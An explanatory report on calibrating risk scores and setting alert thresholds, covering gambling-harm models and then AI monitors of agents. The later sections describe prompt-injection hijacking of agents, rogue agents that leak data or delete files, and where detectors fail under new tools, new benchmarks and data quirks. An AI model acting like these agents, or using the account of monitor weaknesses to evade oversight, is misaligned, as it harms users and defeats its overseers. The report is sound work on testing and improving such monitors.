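A reliability curve is the usual way to check whether a model's probabilities can be taken literally. Researchers sort held-out cases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they plot the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that turned out to be harmful on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If only 30% of cases with predictions around 80% are harmful, their point falls well below the diagonal, and the model is overestimating their risk.

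The expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between predicted and observed shares, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Liu found an average error of 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 when the classes were balanced by discarding common cases. In a dataset with 1.4% positive cases, discarding raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases. But the comparison model meant to show this was also trained on a balanced sample, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a small sample from that of a false base rate.

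A single figure for calibration error can mislead when harm is rare, because nearly all cases fall in the lowest bin. If 1% of customers self-exclude, a model that gives every customer a probability of 1% has a calibration error of zero but can't identify which customers will do so. The highest bins matter most to an operator, but they contain few cases. If a bin holds 20 cases and two are harmful, the observed share is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

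When the only thing that has changed is the base rate, there is a simple correction. A calibrated score already contains the prior odds of the training data. Dividing the score's odds by those leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the prior odds of the new setting gives:

new odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If a model trained on data in which half the cases were harmful gives a case a score of 0.80, the odds from the score are 0.80 to 0.20, or 4. The prior odds in the training data were 1. If 2% of cases in the new setting are harmful, the new prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1/49. Multiplying 4 by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old gives odds of 4/49, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 49), or about 7.5%.

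| Score from a model trained on half harmful cases | Probability where 2% are harmful | Probability where 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.95 | 28% | 0.19% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 0.98% |

The correction works only if harmful and harmless cases each produce the same patterns of behaviour, at the same rates, in both settings. Only the proportion of harmful cases may change. Suppose 20% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones scored 0.80 in the original data, which is where the odds of 4 came from. If 10% of harmless cases score 0.80 in the new setting, the likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 4, and the true probability is 3.9% instead of 7.5%.

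SMOTE can break this condition during training, because its artificial cases change what the rare group looks like. Liu found that the correction repaired the probabilities after discarding but not after SMOTE, so applying it to the balanced scores of Percy and colleagues would be unsafe. An alternative is to recalibrate by fitting a new curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data. In Liu's tests, this cut the average error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021. But recalibration needs labelled cases from the setting where the model will run, including enough harmful ones to fit the curve. If the model was trained on self-exclusion, both methods can only improve its estimate of the probability of self-exclusion, which is different from the probability of harm.

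### Other brands and later years

Some differences between settings come from the gambling product itself. Ghaharian and colleagues give the example of Australian sites that let players cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money instead. A model trained on data from those sites might rely heavily on cancelled withdrawals, but Great Britain has banned the feature, so British problem gamblers could not show that sign.

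*Evaluating the generalizability of payment behavioral profiles across gambling brands* (Ghaharian, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether patterns of deposits and withdrawals carry over from one brand to another. An algorithm sorted 2,286 customers of a casino-focused brand into five groups by their payment patterns. The researchers then repeated the sorting on 5,580 customers of a sports-focused brand and separately assigned them to the original five groups. Two large low-risk groups appeared in both brands, but three smaller groups with possible signs of risk matched only in part.

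This complicates the base-rate correction, because the patterns that carried over least well were the ones a monitor would be meant to detect. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers had no measure of who was harmed and inferred "risk" from the payments. Small groups are also harder to reproduce than large ones, even when nothing has changed. Casino players and sports bettors gamble differently, so two casino brands might have matched better.

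The passage of time seems to do less harm than a change of product. In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2023, published 2024) retested two models on the Quebec website that had supplied their original data. The models predicted PGSI results, not self-exclusion. Recall and the false-positive rate at the old thresholds changed significantly between 2019 and 2022, which the researchers suggest was because both the players' behaviour and their PGSI results had shifted. Choosing new thresholds brought the two rates back to their earlier levels. Murch and Kairouz report nearly identical recall for the two years, but this may therefore describe the models after the thresholds were adjusted.

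In the same study, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by about 7% for the PGSI cut-off of 8. This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, so it rises when problem gamblers become more common, even if the model is no better at recognising them. The models were still useful after 30 months, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. This was also a fairly easy test, because the website and the survey were the same. Nobody could have reset the thresholds without the second survey.

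### A suspicion score tuned on constructed cases

Suppose an AI monitor rates agent sessions for suspicion from 1 to 10, and its developers have tuned it on constructed test cases, half of them harmful. To know what an 8 means, they must check how often sessions with that score are harmful. Suppose 80% of them are in the test set, but only 1 in 10,000 of all real sessions is harmful. Adjusting for that lower rate, a real session that scores 8 has a 0.04% chance of being harmful, or about 1 in 2,500.

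Even that figure assumes that real sessions look like the constructed ones. Test writers may make misbehaviour more blatant than it is in practice, so real harmful sessions would score lower. Real harmless work also includes failed commands, strange requests and authorised deletions that a test set may lack, and some of these could score 8. Constructed cases can also contain accidental clues. Percy and colleagues found that they could classify 95–98% of gamblers correctly by including variables such as total days gambled, simply because self-excluders' records stopped early. They removed those variables because such information would not help to spot a current customer at risk. A monitor that reads whole transcripts could pick up similar clues, such as a file name that appears only in staged attacks, and its developers might not notice.

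The developers can estimate the false-positive rate at a threshold of 8 fairly easily. Almost all real sessions are harmless, so the share of them that score 8 or more is a good estimate, if slightly too high. If 2% of harmless test sessions reach 8 but only 0.1% of real sessions do, the developers should plan for 0.1%. Recall is much harder to check, because that takes a good number of real harmful sessions, including ones the monitor missed. Without those, the developers can choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts, but they can estimate its recall only from the constructed cases. They would also need to repeat these checks after each change to the agent or the monitor, since either can change what a score of 8 means.

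## Operators' accuracy claims and the choice of who gets flagged

Companies that sell or run player-tracking models often advertise them with a single accuracy figure. The vendor Sustainable Interaction claims more than 80%, the vendor Mindway AI 87%, and the gambling operator Entain over 90%. Ghaharian and colleagues, who collected these figures, consider them almost impossible to evaluate. If 10% of players have a gambling problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. In the same population, an 87% accurate model could catch 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flag 12% of other players, or catch no problem gamblers and wrongly flag 3% of other players.

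The figures also do not show which model is best, because companies may define risk differently, test on populations with different base rates, or test a model on the same players they trained it on. No outside body reviews the claims, and a company whose model does badly can choose not to publish the results.

Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, reviewed 11 commercial models, six built by gambling companies for their own use and five sold by vendors. The public descriptions were mostly general or promotional, so the researchers could not compare the models' data, methods or performance. Only one came with sample code. One vendor, Xuvi, advertises that clients can customise what counts as problematic on their platforms, so two operators with the same software and similar customers could report very different numbers of people at risk.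 The 31 academic studies in the review were only slightly more open, with four sharing their data and five their code.

### A shared test for gambling models

Ghaharian and colleagues propose benchmarks, which are shared sets of player records with known outcomes that anyone could use to test a model. The sets would differ in the length of the records, the type of gambling and how regularly the customers play. In one example, a model uses a casino customer's first seven days of play to predict whether the customer will score 5 or more on the PGSI six months later. A set limited to regular players would help settle the doubt about the Quebec results, because a model could not do well just by separating heavy gamblers from dormant accounts. To protect trade secrets, a company could submit only its predictions, or a packaged copy of its software for the organisers to run on hidden data.

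The main obstacle is getting the records, which operators treat as commercially sensitive. The closest thing to a benchmark so far is an old set of accounts from a single operator, the betting site bwin. In the Netherlands, Dialogic's *Data collection and sharing for research into online gambling* (2025) examined the technical, legal and organisational barriers to giving researchers player-level data. One of Dialogic's options is a central intermediary that would give each player a pseudonym, so researchers could link accounts at different operators without learning who the player is.

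Researchers also disagree about what the models should predict. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that harm-detection studies test models against stand-ins for harm rather than clinical diagnoses. Ghaharian and colleagues therefore suggest several benchmarks with different outcomes. Each would need a very large sample to include enough problem gamblers, and regular updates as games and rules change. An operator would still have to recalculate precision for the base rate among its own customers.

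Some regulators are turning to their own models. Spain's regulator has a legal mandate to build one that every licensed operator must use. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator published an open-source model, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* (2026). The researchers trained it on data that included every bet at 13 Dutch online casinos over two years. They obtained the data through a law that requires casinos to share it for independent research. The regulator can now compare its own risk scores with an operator's, but if the scores for a customer differ, it still needs separate evidence of harm to know which is right.

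### Setting a threshold from costs

However good a model is, someone has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. One way is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a customer is being harmed, C the cost of an unneeded intervention, and B the net benefit of a needed one. An intervention gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

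p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B)

Suppose an unneeded phone call causes a loss of 20, counting staff time and the customer's annoyance, and a needed one brings a net benefit of 500. A call is then worth making if the customer's chance of being harmed is above a threshold of 20/520, or about 3.8%. At a 5% chance, the expected benefit of calling is 25, which exceeds the expected loss of 19. At 3%, the expected benefit is 15, which is less than the expected loss of 19.4. At the threshold, there are 25 unneeded calls for every needed one. An operator can therefore be right to act on flags that are mostly false, if an unneeded action does little harm and a needed one brings a large benefit.

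The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, because p has to be a real probability. If a model is trained on data in which half the customers were harmed but is used where only 2% are, a raw score of 3.8% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.08%. Calling a customer with that score loses almost 20 on average. The correct cut-off on the raw scores is 66%.

B, the benefit of a call, is also hard to estimate. Delfabbro and colleagues, one of whom worked for the operator Kindred, found evidence that spending limits, messages and feedback can help in the short term, but called for more research on long-term effects. If B were 100 instead of 500, the threshold would rise from 3.8% to about 17%.

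Responses differ in their benefits and drawbacks, so an operator choosing among several needs several thresholds. Alongside the phone call, the table lists two invented responses. Its last column gives the probability above which each response has the highest expected value of the three.

| Response | C | B | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated message | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
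| Phone call | 20 | 500 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Betting restriction | 300 | 1,000 | 23% | 36% |

A restriction is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm passes 23%, but a call is better still until the probability reaches 36%, because it has half the benefit and a small fraction of the downside. With a single threshold, the operator would either restrict many people who needed only a call or call people who needed a restriction.

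An operator with a fixed staff budget sets the threshold differently, by ranking its customers. If staff can make 200 calls a month, they call the 200 customers with the highest scores, and the threshold is the 200th-highest score. Only the ranking matters, so the scores needn't be calibrated. But the threshold depends on the size of the team and the number of customers. If the number of customers doubles and the team stays the same size, the threshold goes up even though nobody's risk has changed.

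Calibrated scores are still useful because they show whether the team is the right size. If the 200th customer has a 10% chance of being harmed, many people above the 3.8% threshold will get no call, and more staff would be worth hiring. If the 200th customer has a 1% chance, some of the calls do more harm than good.

### Thresholds tried on real customers

PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), commissioned by the charity GambleAware, tested several thresholds on real customers. PwC sent a survey to more than 160,000 customers of Bet365, Ladbrokes, Sky Betting & Gaming and William Hill. Of the 10,635 who replied, 675, or 6.3%, were problem gamblers. PwC linked all the respondents' answers to their account records and built a model on 22 markers. Eight were demographic, such as age and employment, and 14 were behavioural, such as failed deposits and large swings in daily losses.

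PwC trained the model on PGSI results because it considered self-exclusion a poor stand-in for harm. In its survey, 80% of problem gamblers had never self-excluded, and only 31% of those who had self-excluded were problem gamblers. That 31% is far below the three quarters found in surveys of self-excluders elsewhere, perhaps because PwC surveyed active customers, so the self-excluders in its sample had either returned to gambling or excluded themselves only from another site.

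An early version of the model, with 18 of the markers, had an AUROC of 0.905, much higher than the 0.75 typical of models that use one operator's records, but its test was easier. PwC compared problem gamblers only with people who scored zero on the PGSI and left out the 6,013 customers who scored 1 to 7, who would have included many of the hard negatives. This also raised the base rate from 6.3% to 14.6%. PwC then narrowed the analysis to four groups of customers with riskier patterns of play. It reports that this raised the base rate to 33.5%, although its other figures imply about 37%.

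PwC used three thresholds as illustrations. The last column of the table gives the estimated precision among all customers in the four riskier groups, of whom about 12% were problem gamblers.

| Threshold | Relative cost of errors | Customers flagged | Recall | Precision in PwC's sample | Precision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm | 48% | 81% | 62% | about 28% |
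| Middle | Both are equally bad | 32% | 62% | 71% | about 37% |
| High | A false alarm is three times as bad as a miss | 7% | 16% | 85% | about 58% |

The estimates in the last column are probably too high, because they assume that customers who scored 1 to 7 are as easy to tell from problem gamblers as those who scored zero. PwC acknowledges that its precision figures are likely inflated. Using a separate threshold for each of the four groups raised recall from 16% to 26% at the high setting, while precision stayed at about 86%.

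PwC suggested that the operator put customers above the low threshold on a watch list, contact those above the middle one and limit the betting of those above the high one. PwC also identified 39 daily triggers, such as a sharp increase in the number of bets after a losing day, for risky play that builds up too fast for a long-term score to catch.

Choosing the best threshold helps little when the signal is weak. In *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers*, Edson, Louderback and colleagues (2025) studied 36,331 sports bettors on bwin and 34,596 daily fantasy sports players on DraftKings. Their grant came from a centre that receives gambling-industry money. They measured loss chasing as larger bets after a loss, bets at longer odds, and shorter gaps between bets. For each measure, they looked for the threshold in a customer's first 30 days that best predicted later self-exclusion.

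The best-performing thresholds maximised Youden's index, as in the French study. With calibrated scores, this rule flags everyone whose risk is above average, much like PwC's low threshold. In the first month, about half the customers exceeded each threshold. Only 3.2% of the sports bettors and 0.4% of the fantasy players had self-excluded, so even if all of them had been flagged, precision would have been about 6% for sports bettors and under 1% for fantasy players. The best models that combined the three thresholds had an AUROC of 0.60 for sports bettors and 0.70 for fantasy players, with very low recall.

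The researchers then tested whether the thresholds predicted growing losses. Among sports bettors, the optimised thresholds for two of the three measures did slightly better than splitting customers at the median. The effects were no longer statistically significant in a check that adjusted differently for the size of customers' bets. Among fantasy players, no measure of chasing reliably predicted growing losses.

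### What regulators require and what staff do

According to Marionneau and colleagues, the UK Gambling Commission lists seven kinds of indicator for operators to monitor: the amount a customer spends, patterns of spending, time, gambling behaviour, contacts from the customer, use of tools such as spending limits, and account indicators. The Commission's licence code also requires online operators to respond automatically to strong signs of harm and to have a person review each case, but each operator decides which signs count as strong. Other European regulators also usually leave the details to operators. The Dutch regulator is more specific, and its signals include gambling for more than six hours in a day.

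In March 2025 the Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers £686,070. Ghaharian and colleagues report that, among other failings, the company had not identified as possibly at risk a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days, or about £1,800 a day. Some of those stakes may have been rebet winnings, so the customer's losses could have been much smaller. Fines like this give operators a reason to catch the most obvious cases, but they are less useful for judging a threshold, because one missed customer doesn't show how many others the operator missed. Customers may also struggle to put pressure on operators through the courts, since a British court has ruled that gambling companies do not owe them a duty of care.

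Little published evidence shows what staff do once a model flags someone. The operators that PwC consulted relied mainly on manual reviews, in which trained staff spoke to customers or looked up their jobs and lifestyles on Facebook and LinkedIn. Where operators used automated analysis, it was often only the first step. In Swedish interviews cited by Marionneau and colleagues, people with gambling problems said they had been allowed to keep playing without any intervention, despite clearly excessive play. According to AlienWP, Dutch operators have told their regulator that problem gamblers often ignore calls and delete warning emails.

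PwC also compared its model with staff decisions. It asked all four operators for data on customers whom staff had identified as problem gamblers, but only one supplied suitable data, covering 36 customers. The model caught 81% of them at the low threshold and 31% at the high one. Precision was only 45% and 62% respectively, even after PwC adjusted the base rate to 14.6%. Either the model flagged too many people, or staff had missed problem gamblers whom the model found. PwC could not tell which without survey answers from those customers. The comparison also doesn't show how often staff dismissed a correct flag, or whether frequent false alarms made them less careful.

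### Who sets the threshold

The operator that sets the threshold also earns money from the people it might flag. Excessive gamblers account for about 60% of online casinos' revenue, according to figures from the French regulator cited by the University of Amsterdam. These are people who gamble often and for long periods, with serious consequences, so the group may not match the PGSI's definition of problem gamblers, but it is the group a model should find.

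This could change the threshold that the cost rule gives. In the earlier example, a needed call brought a net benefit of 500, most of it to the customer. Suppose the operator gains 200 from a needed call by avoiding fines and complaints, but loses 150 in revenue because the customer gambles less. Its own B is then 50. If an unneeded call also costs it 50, because some customers take offence and leave, its threshold is 50% instead of 3.8%. With calibrated scores, 50% is also the threshold that maximises accuracy. An operator could therefore choose the threshold that is best for its own finances, miss most of the customers worth calling, and truthfully advertise the highest accuracy its model can reach.

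The evidence that operators do this is suggestive at best. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of two samples of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% exceeded any risk threshold, far below most estimates of problem gambling online. They suggest the thresholds may be too high or the indicators poorly chosen. Self-interest could explain the low rate, but so could weak indicators or a large number of occasional bettors. Marionneau and colleagues also found a commercial product that offers the same customer-sorting algorithm for harm prevention, promotions and customer retention.

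The industry replies that protecting customers is good for business. InGame reported that Stephen Aupy, a business development manager at Mindway AI, told an industry conference that the supposed conflict with profit was a "false narrative" and that operators want to retain their players. This is plausible for customers who would otherwise run out of money or close their accounts. It is less convincing for those who can keep losing for years, and Mindway AI has an interest in the argument because it sells detection software to operators. A stronger argument for operators is that too many interventions can drive customers to competitors. An operator that lowers its threshold alone may lose customers without protecting them, since they can gamble elsewhere. PwC raised the same first-mover problem but left open how operators could coordinate on a common standard.

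An AI developer is in a similar position in some ways. It decides what counts as misbehaviour by its agents, sets the monitor's threshold and chooses which results to publish. False alarms take up staff time and interrupt useful work, while some of the harm from a missed case may fall on other people. Finding serious misbehaviour could also delay a product or attract regulators' attention. But the developer doesn't earn money from misbehaviour the way a casino does from problem gambling. An agent that deletes files or leaks data inside the company harms the developer directly, so the developer has a strong reason to catch such cases. The conflict of interest is probably greater when the harm falls on outsiders, or when the misbehaviour makes the agent look more productive.

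The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability of harm at which a session is worth reviewing. If a review costs 20 and catching a harmful session is worth 1,000,000, that threshold is 0.002%. This is below the base rate of 0.01% in the million-session example, so even a session picked at random would be worth reviewing. No company has enough staff to review every session by hand, so the budget, rather than the cost rule, would determine how many sessions people read. If a developer publishes only its threshold or its number of alerts, outsiders can't tell whether it chose that number because the remaining sessions were safe or because it had no one left to check them.

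## Detectors of hijacked AI agents tested at realistic attack rates

An AI agent is hijacked when text planted in a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, redirects it from the user's task to an attacker's goal. A detector reads the record of the agent's tool calls, and sometimes the tools' output, and scores how likely it is that the agent has been hijacked.

Most published scores for these detectors come from tests with far more attacks than an operator is likely to see. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that contained both harmful and harmless sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations. The researchers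 then ran their own tests and calculated precision for attack rates of 1% to 10%.

### Data, detectors and thresholds

The main collection, AgentDrift, holds 12,536 AI-generated sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. Attackers succeed in 5,536 of them. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look like attacks. The main test used 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives. A second collection came from recorded runs of commercial AI models in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and had 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

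The simplest detector used ten features of a session, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' output. A second added counts of how often the agent used each tool. A third was a small neural network that processed the tool calls in order, and a fourth used only the words in the session. The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that asks a general-purpose AI model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' output, so it can't search for the planted text.

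For the trained detectors, the researchers set the threshold at the score that caught 80% of attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck used its built-in rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong. The researchers never adjusted a threshold to suit the test data, which an operator couldn't do either, because it doesn't know in advance which sessions are attacks.

### Precision at a 2% attack rate

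The table gives the results on AgentDrift. The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Words | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
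| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, commercial model | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 324 |

The second detector raises about twelve false alarms for every correct flag, so an analyst would open about a fifth of all sessions to find 15 of the 20 attacks in every thousand sessions. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacks, its precision would fall to 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for each correct flag.

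The sequence model does better, with about three false alarms per correct flag. Its threshold turned out stricter than planned, so it caught only 68% of the attacks instead of the intended 80%, but it also raised fewer false alarms. This explains only part of its higher precision. A flag from the sequence model multiplies the odds of an attack by about 15, compared with 4 for the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts.

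The word-based detector raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions, but that sample is too small to rule out a true false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, precision would be 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks, but only about 2% if 1 in 10,000 were. The detector also relied on quirks of the data, which the researchers discovered when they tried it on AgentDojo.

### Hard negatives

Precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix with 27% hard negatives. Replacing all the ordinary sessions with hard negatives would lower precision as much as cutting the attack rate from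 2% to about 0.6%.

Nobody knows the right mix for a real company, and it probably varies. Agents that do security work, for instance, may read a lot of text about attacks. When Google scanned public web pages for planted instructions, the early results included many research papers, blog posts and security articles that only discussed the subject.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) made hard negatives by copying sessions in which an agent carried out a harmful request and changing each copy so that the agent refused at the first harmful commitment. With most of the AI models tested, monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, although the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of only 10% on ordinary harmless sessions.

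Some of these flags may still be useful. A refusal is a false alarm for a team looking for misbehaving agents, but a team looking for malicious users might want to see it. Abbasi and colleagues scored failed attacks separately. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of them with the open model and 6% with the commercial one. A security team would probably want to know about these attempts even though the agent ignored them. Before calculating precision, the operator therefore has to decide what its staff are looking for.

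### New tools and a second benchmark

Companies keep giving agents new tools, so some of the tools an agent uses will be missing from a detector's training data. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names during testing. With every name hidden, AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 for the sequence model and from 0.879 to 0.787 for the detector with tool counts. The simple behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool names, stayed at 0.830, so the worst of the three became the best. The ranking reversed when roughly half of the tool calls were to known tools.

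The sequence model's false-positive rate also rose from 4.5% to 74%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be only 2.7% even if it caught every attack, compared with 2% for checking sessions at random.

Much of this happened because every tool in the training data was known, so the sequence model never learned to use its "unknown tool" input. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed the problem. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names were hidden in the test.

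Thresholds can fail even without such a gap. Another detector used a general language model to convert the text of each step into numbers, so it treated new tool names like any other text. The researchers trained it on four areas of work and tested it on the fifth. AUROC was at least 0.904 in every area, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of them, and recall fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email. As with the Quebec gambling models, the scores still ranked cases well, but the old thresholds no longer worked.

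An operator with no labelled attacks can at least reset the threshold to restore the usual number of alerts. The researchers tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new area. It lowered the false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27%. Resetting the threshold limits the workload but can't make the detector better at recognising attacks.

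Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so its sessions do contain patterns that help distinguish hijacked sessions from harmless ones.

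The cues that separated attacked sessions from ordinary ones were often accidents of how the data were made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one. A rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The word-based detector could therefore score almost perfectly on either collection without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. After training on AgentDrift, it flagged nothing in AgentDojo.

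AlignmentCheck was not trained on either collection, and it did work on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using the open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.934 using the commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Judging whether an action serves the user's request may be closer to the real task than looking for familiar words. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

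Even so, its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 9.6% with the open model. With the commercial model it was 32% (uncertainty range 20% to 59%), and on AgentDrift it was 5.4%. A company that had seen only the AgentDojo result would expect about two false alarms per correct flag, but would get about 17 if its own sessions were more like AgentDrift's. Flagging a session for any one suspicious step probably adds to the false alarms, especially in long sessions.

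Abbasi and colleagues recommend that tests report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%. Reports should also describe the harmless cases, the false-positive rate for each kind, and the share of tool calls that involve tools seen in training. Every test should include a simple word-based detector, because a high score for it suggests that the test data contain accidental clues. If a detector fails on a second benchmark, researchers should train one on that benchmark to check whether the task can be learned there. The main advice for operators is to check thresholds on their own sessions before trusting the alerts.

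The study tested transfer in only one direction, between one pair of benchmarks. The two differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of success, so the results can't show which difference caused the failure. AgentDrift is also artificial and comes from one generator, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions. AlignmentCheck ran without its usual input filter. The study did not include attackers who adapt to the detector, and such attackers would probably lower recall.

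### Which base rate to assume

The researchers regard the true rate of hijacking as unknown but probably small. Their 2% attack rate is not an estimate of it, and the size of their test collection limited how low a rate they could test. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about 1 in 100,000, which is one indication of how rare attacks might be. An agent that opened ten random pages per session would meet such a page in about 1 session in 10,000, and many of those instructions would fail to redirect it. But agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can also send emails or documents to a particular target, so the rate could be much higher for some companies.

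Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) assumed a higher base rate in *StepShield*, which tested monitors on coding agents that leak data, delete files or otherwise exceed their instructions. An AI judge caught 95% of the rogue sessions and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. If 8.1% of sessions are rogue, a rate the researchers call realistic, the judge's precision is 60%. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules caught 86% of rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of clean ones, for a precision of 8.9%, compared with 8.1% for flagging every session.

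Felicia and colleagues describe 8.1% as conservative because other studies report failure rates of 24% to 82%. The highest of those rates come from AgentHarm, a test that deliberately gives agents harmful tasks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Felicia and colleagues also note that real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation, which suggests a rate well below 8.1%. The 60% precision is also uncertain because the false-positive rate comes from six flags on 108 clean sessions. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, and precision from about 42% to 77%. But each clean session had the same task as a rogue one, which may have made false alarms more likely than in everyday work.

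*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell from the early steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. On the benchmark's cases, half of which are harmful, the open model Gemma3-27B had a higher average F1 score than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815). When 8% of cases were harmful, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%, although GPT-5.4 missed more of the harmful plans (31% against 14%). None of the seven models in that comparison met the benchmark's own lenient standard, which requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%.

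The 100% means that GPT-5.4 flagged no harmless plan in the test. As with the word-based detector, the true false-positive rate could still be slightly above zero, which would matter if harm were much rarer than 8%. The 8% comes from studies of how often users send malicious requests to chatbots. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is not the rate at which AI models misbehave, and uses it as the closest available substitute.

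F1 has the drawback of depending on the base rate, which is why Gemma and GPT-5.4 change order. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that check citations, notes that a ranking by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is the same at every base rate. The top-ranked tool may not be good enough to use, though. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4%.

The gap between test and practice is even larger for ordinary failures, such as an agent that stops before finishing a task and reports no error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built detectors that use the text and the AI model's internal activity to measure how far a run departs from successful ones. Precision was about 97% to 99%, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so flagging every run would have given 87%. Their combined detector caught 63% of failures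 at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would raise those figures to 38% and 10% but catch only 58% of failures.

Even these estimates are shaky, because the collection had only 21 successful runs. The two false-positive rates are based on two false alarms and one false alarm, respectively. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, and that the team should set the threshold by how many alerts it can handle. They also want the alerts kept in the audit trail, since a company could otherwise use the monitor to find failed runs and discard them.

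The next table compares one detector from each of four studies. The last column applies each detector's recall and false-positive rate to a base rate of 1 in 10,000, as in the million-session example.

| Study | Detector | Base rate assumed | Precision at that rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Sequence of calls | 2% | 24% | 0.15% |
| Felicia and colleagues | AI judge | 8.1% | 60% | 0.17% |
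| *PreAct-Bench* | Gemma3-27B | 8% | 35% | 0.06% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Combined detector | 5% | 25% | 0.06% |

Nearly all of the difference in precision between the AI judge (60%) and the sequence model (24%) comes from the assumed base rates. At the same base rate, their precision is almost equal, but the test collections differ too much to show which detector is better.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

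Researchers can avoid choosing a base rate by fixing the false-positive rate and reporting recall. Pramod and colleagues do this because misuse is common in a benchmark but rare in practice, which makes F1 misleading. A company can also set a false-positive limit using only harmless sessions, without knowing how common misuse is. With a limit of 10%, a monitor that read the whole session and rated the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of hijacks and 94% of cases in which a user spread a harmful request over several messages.

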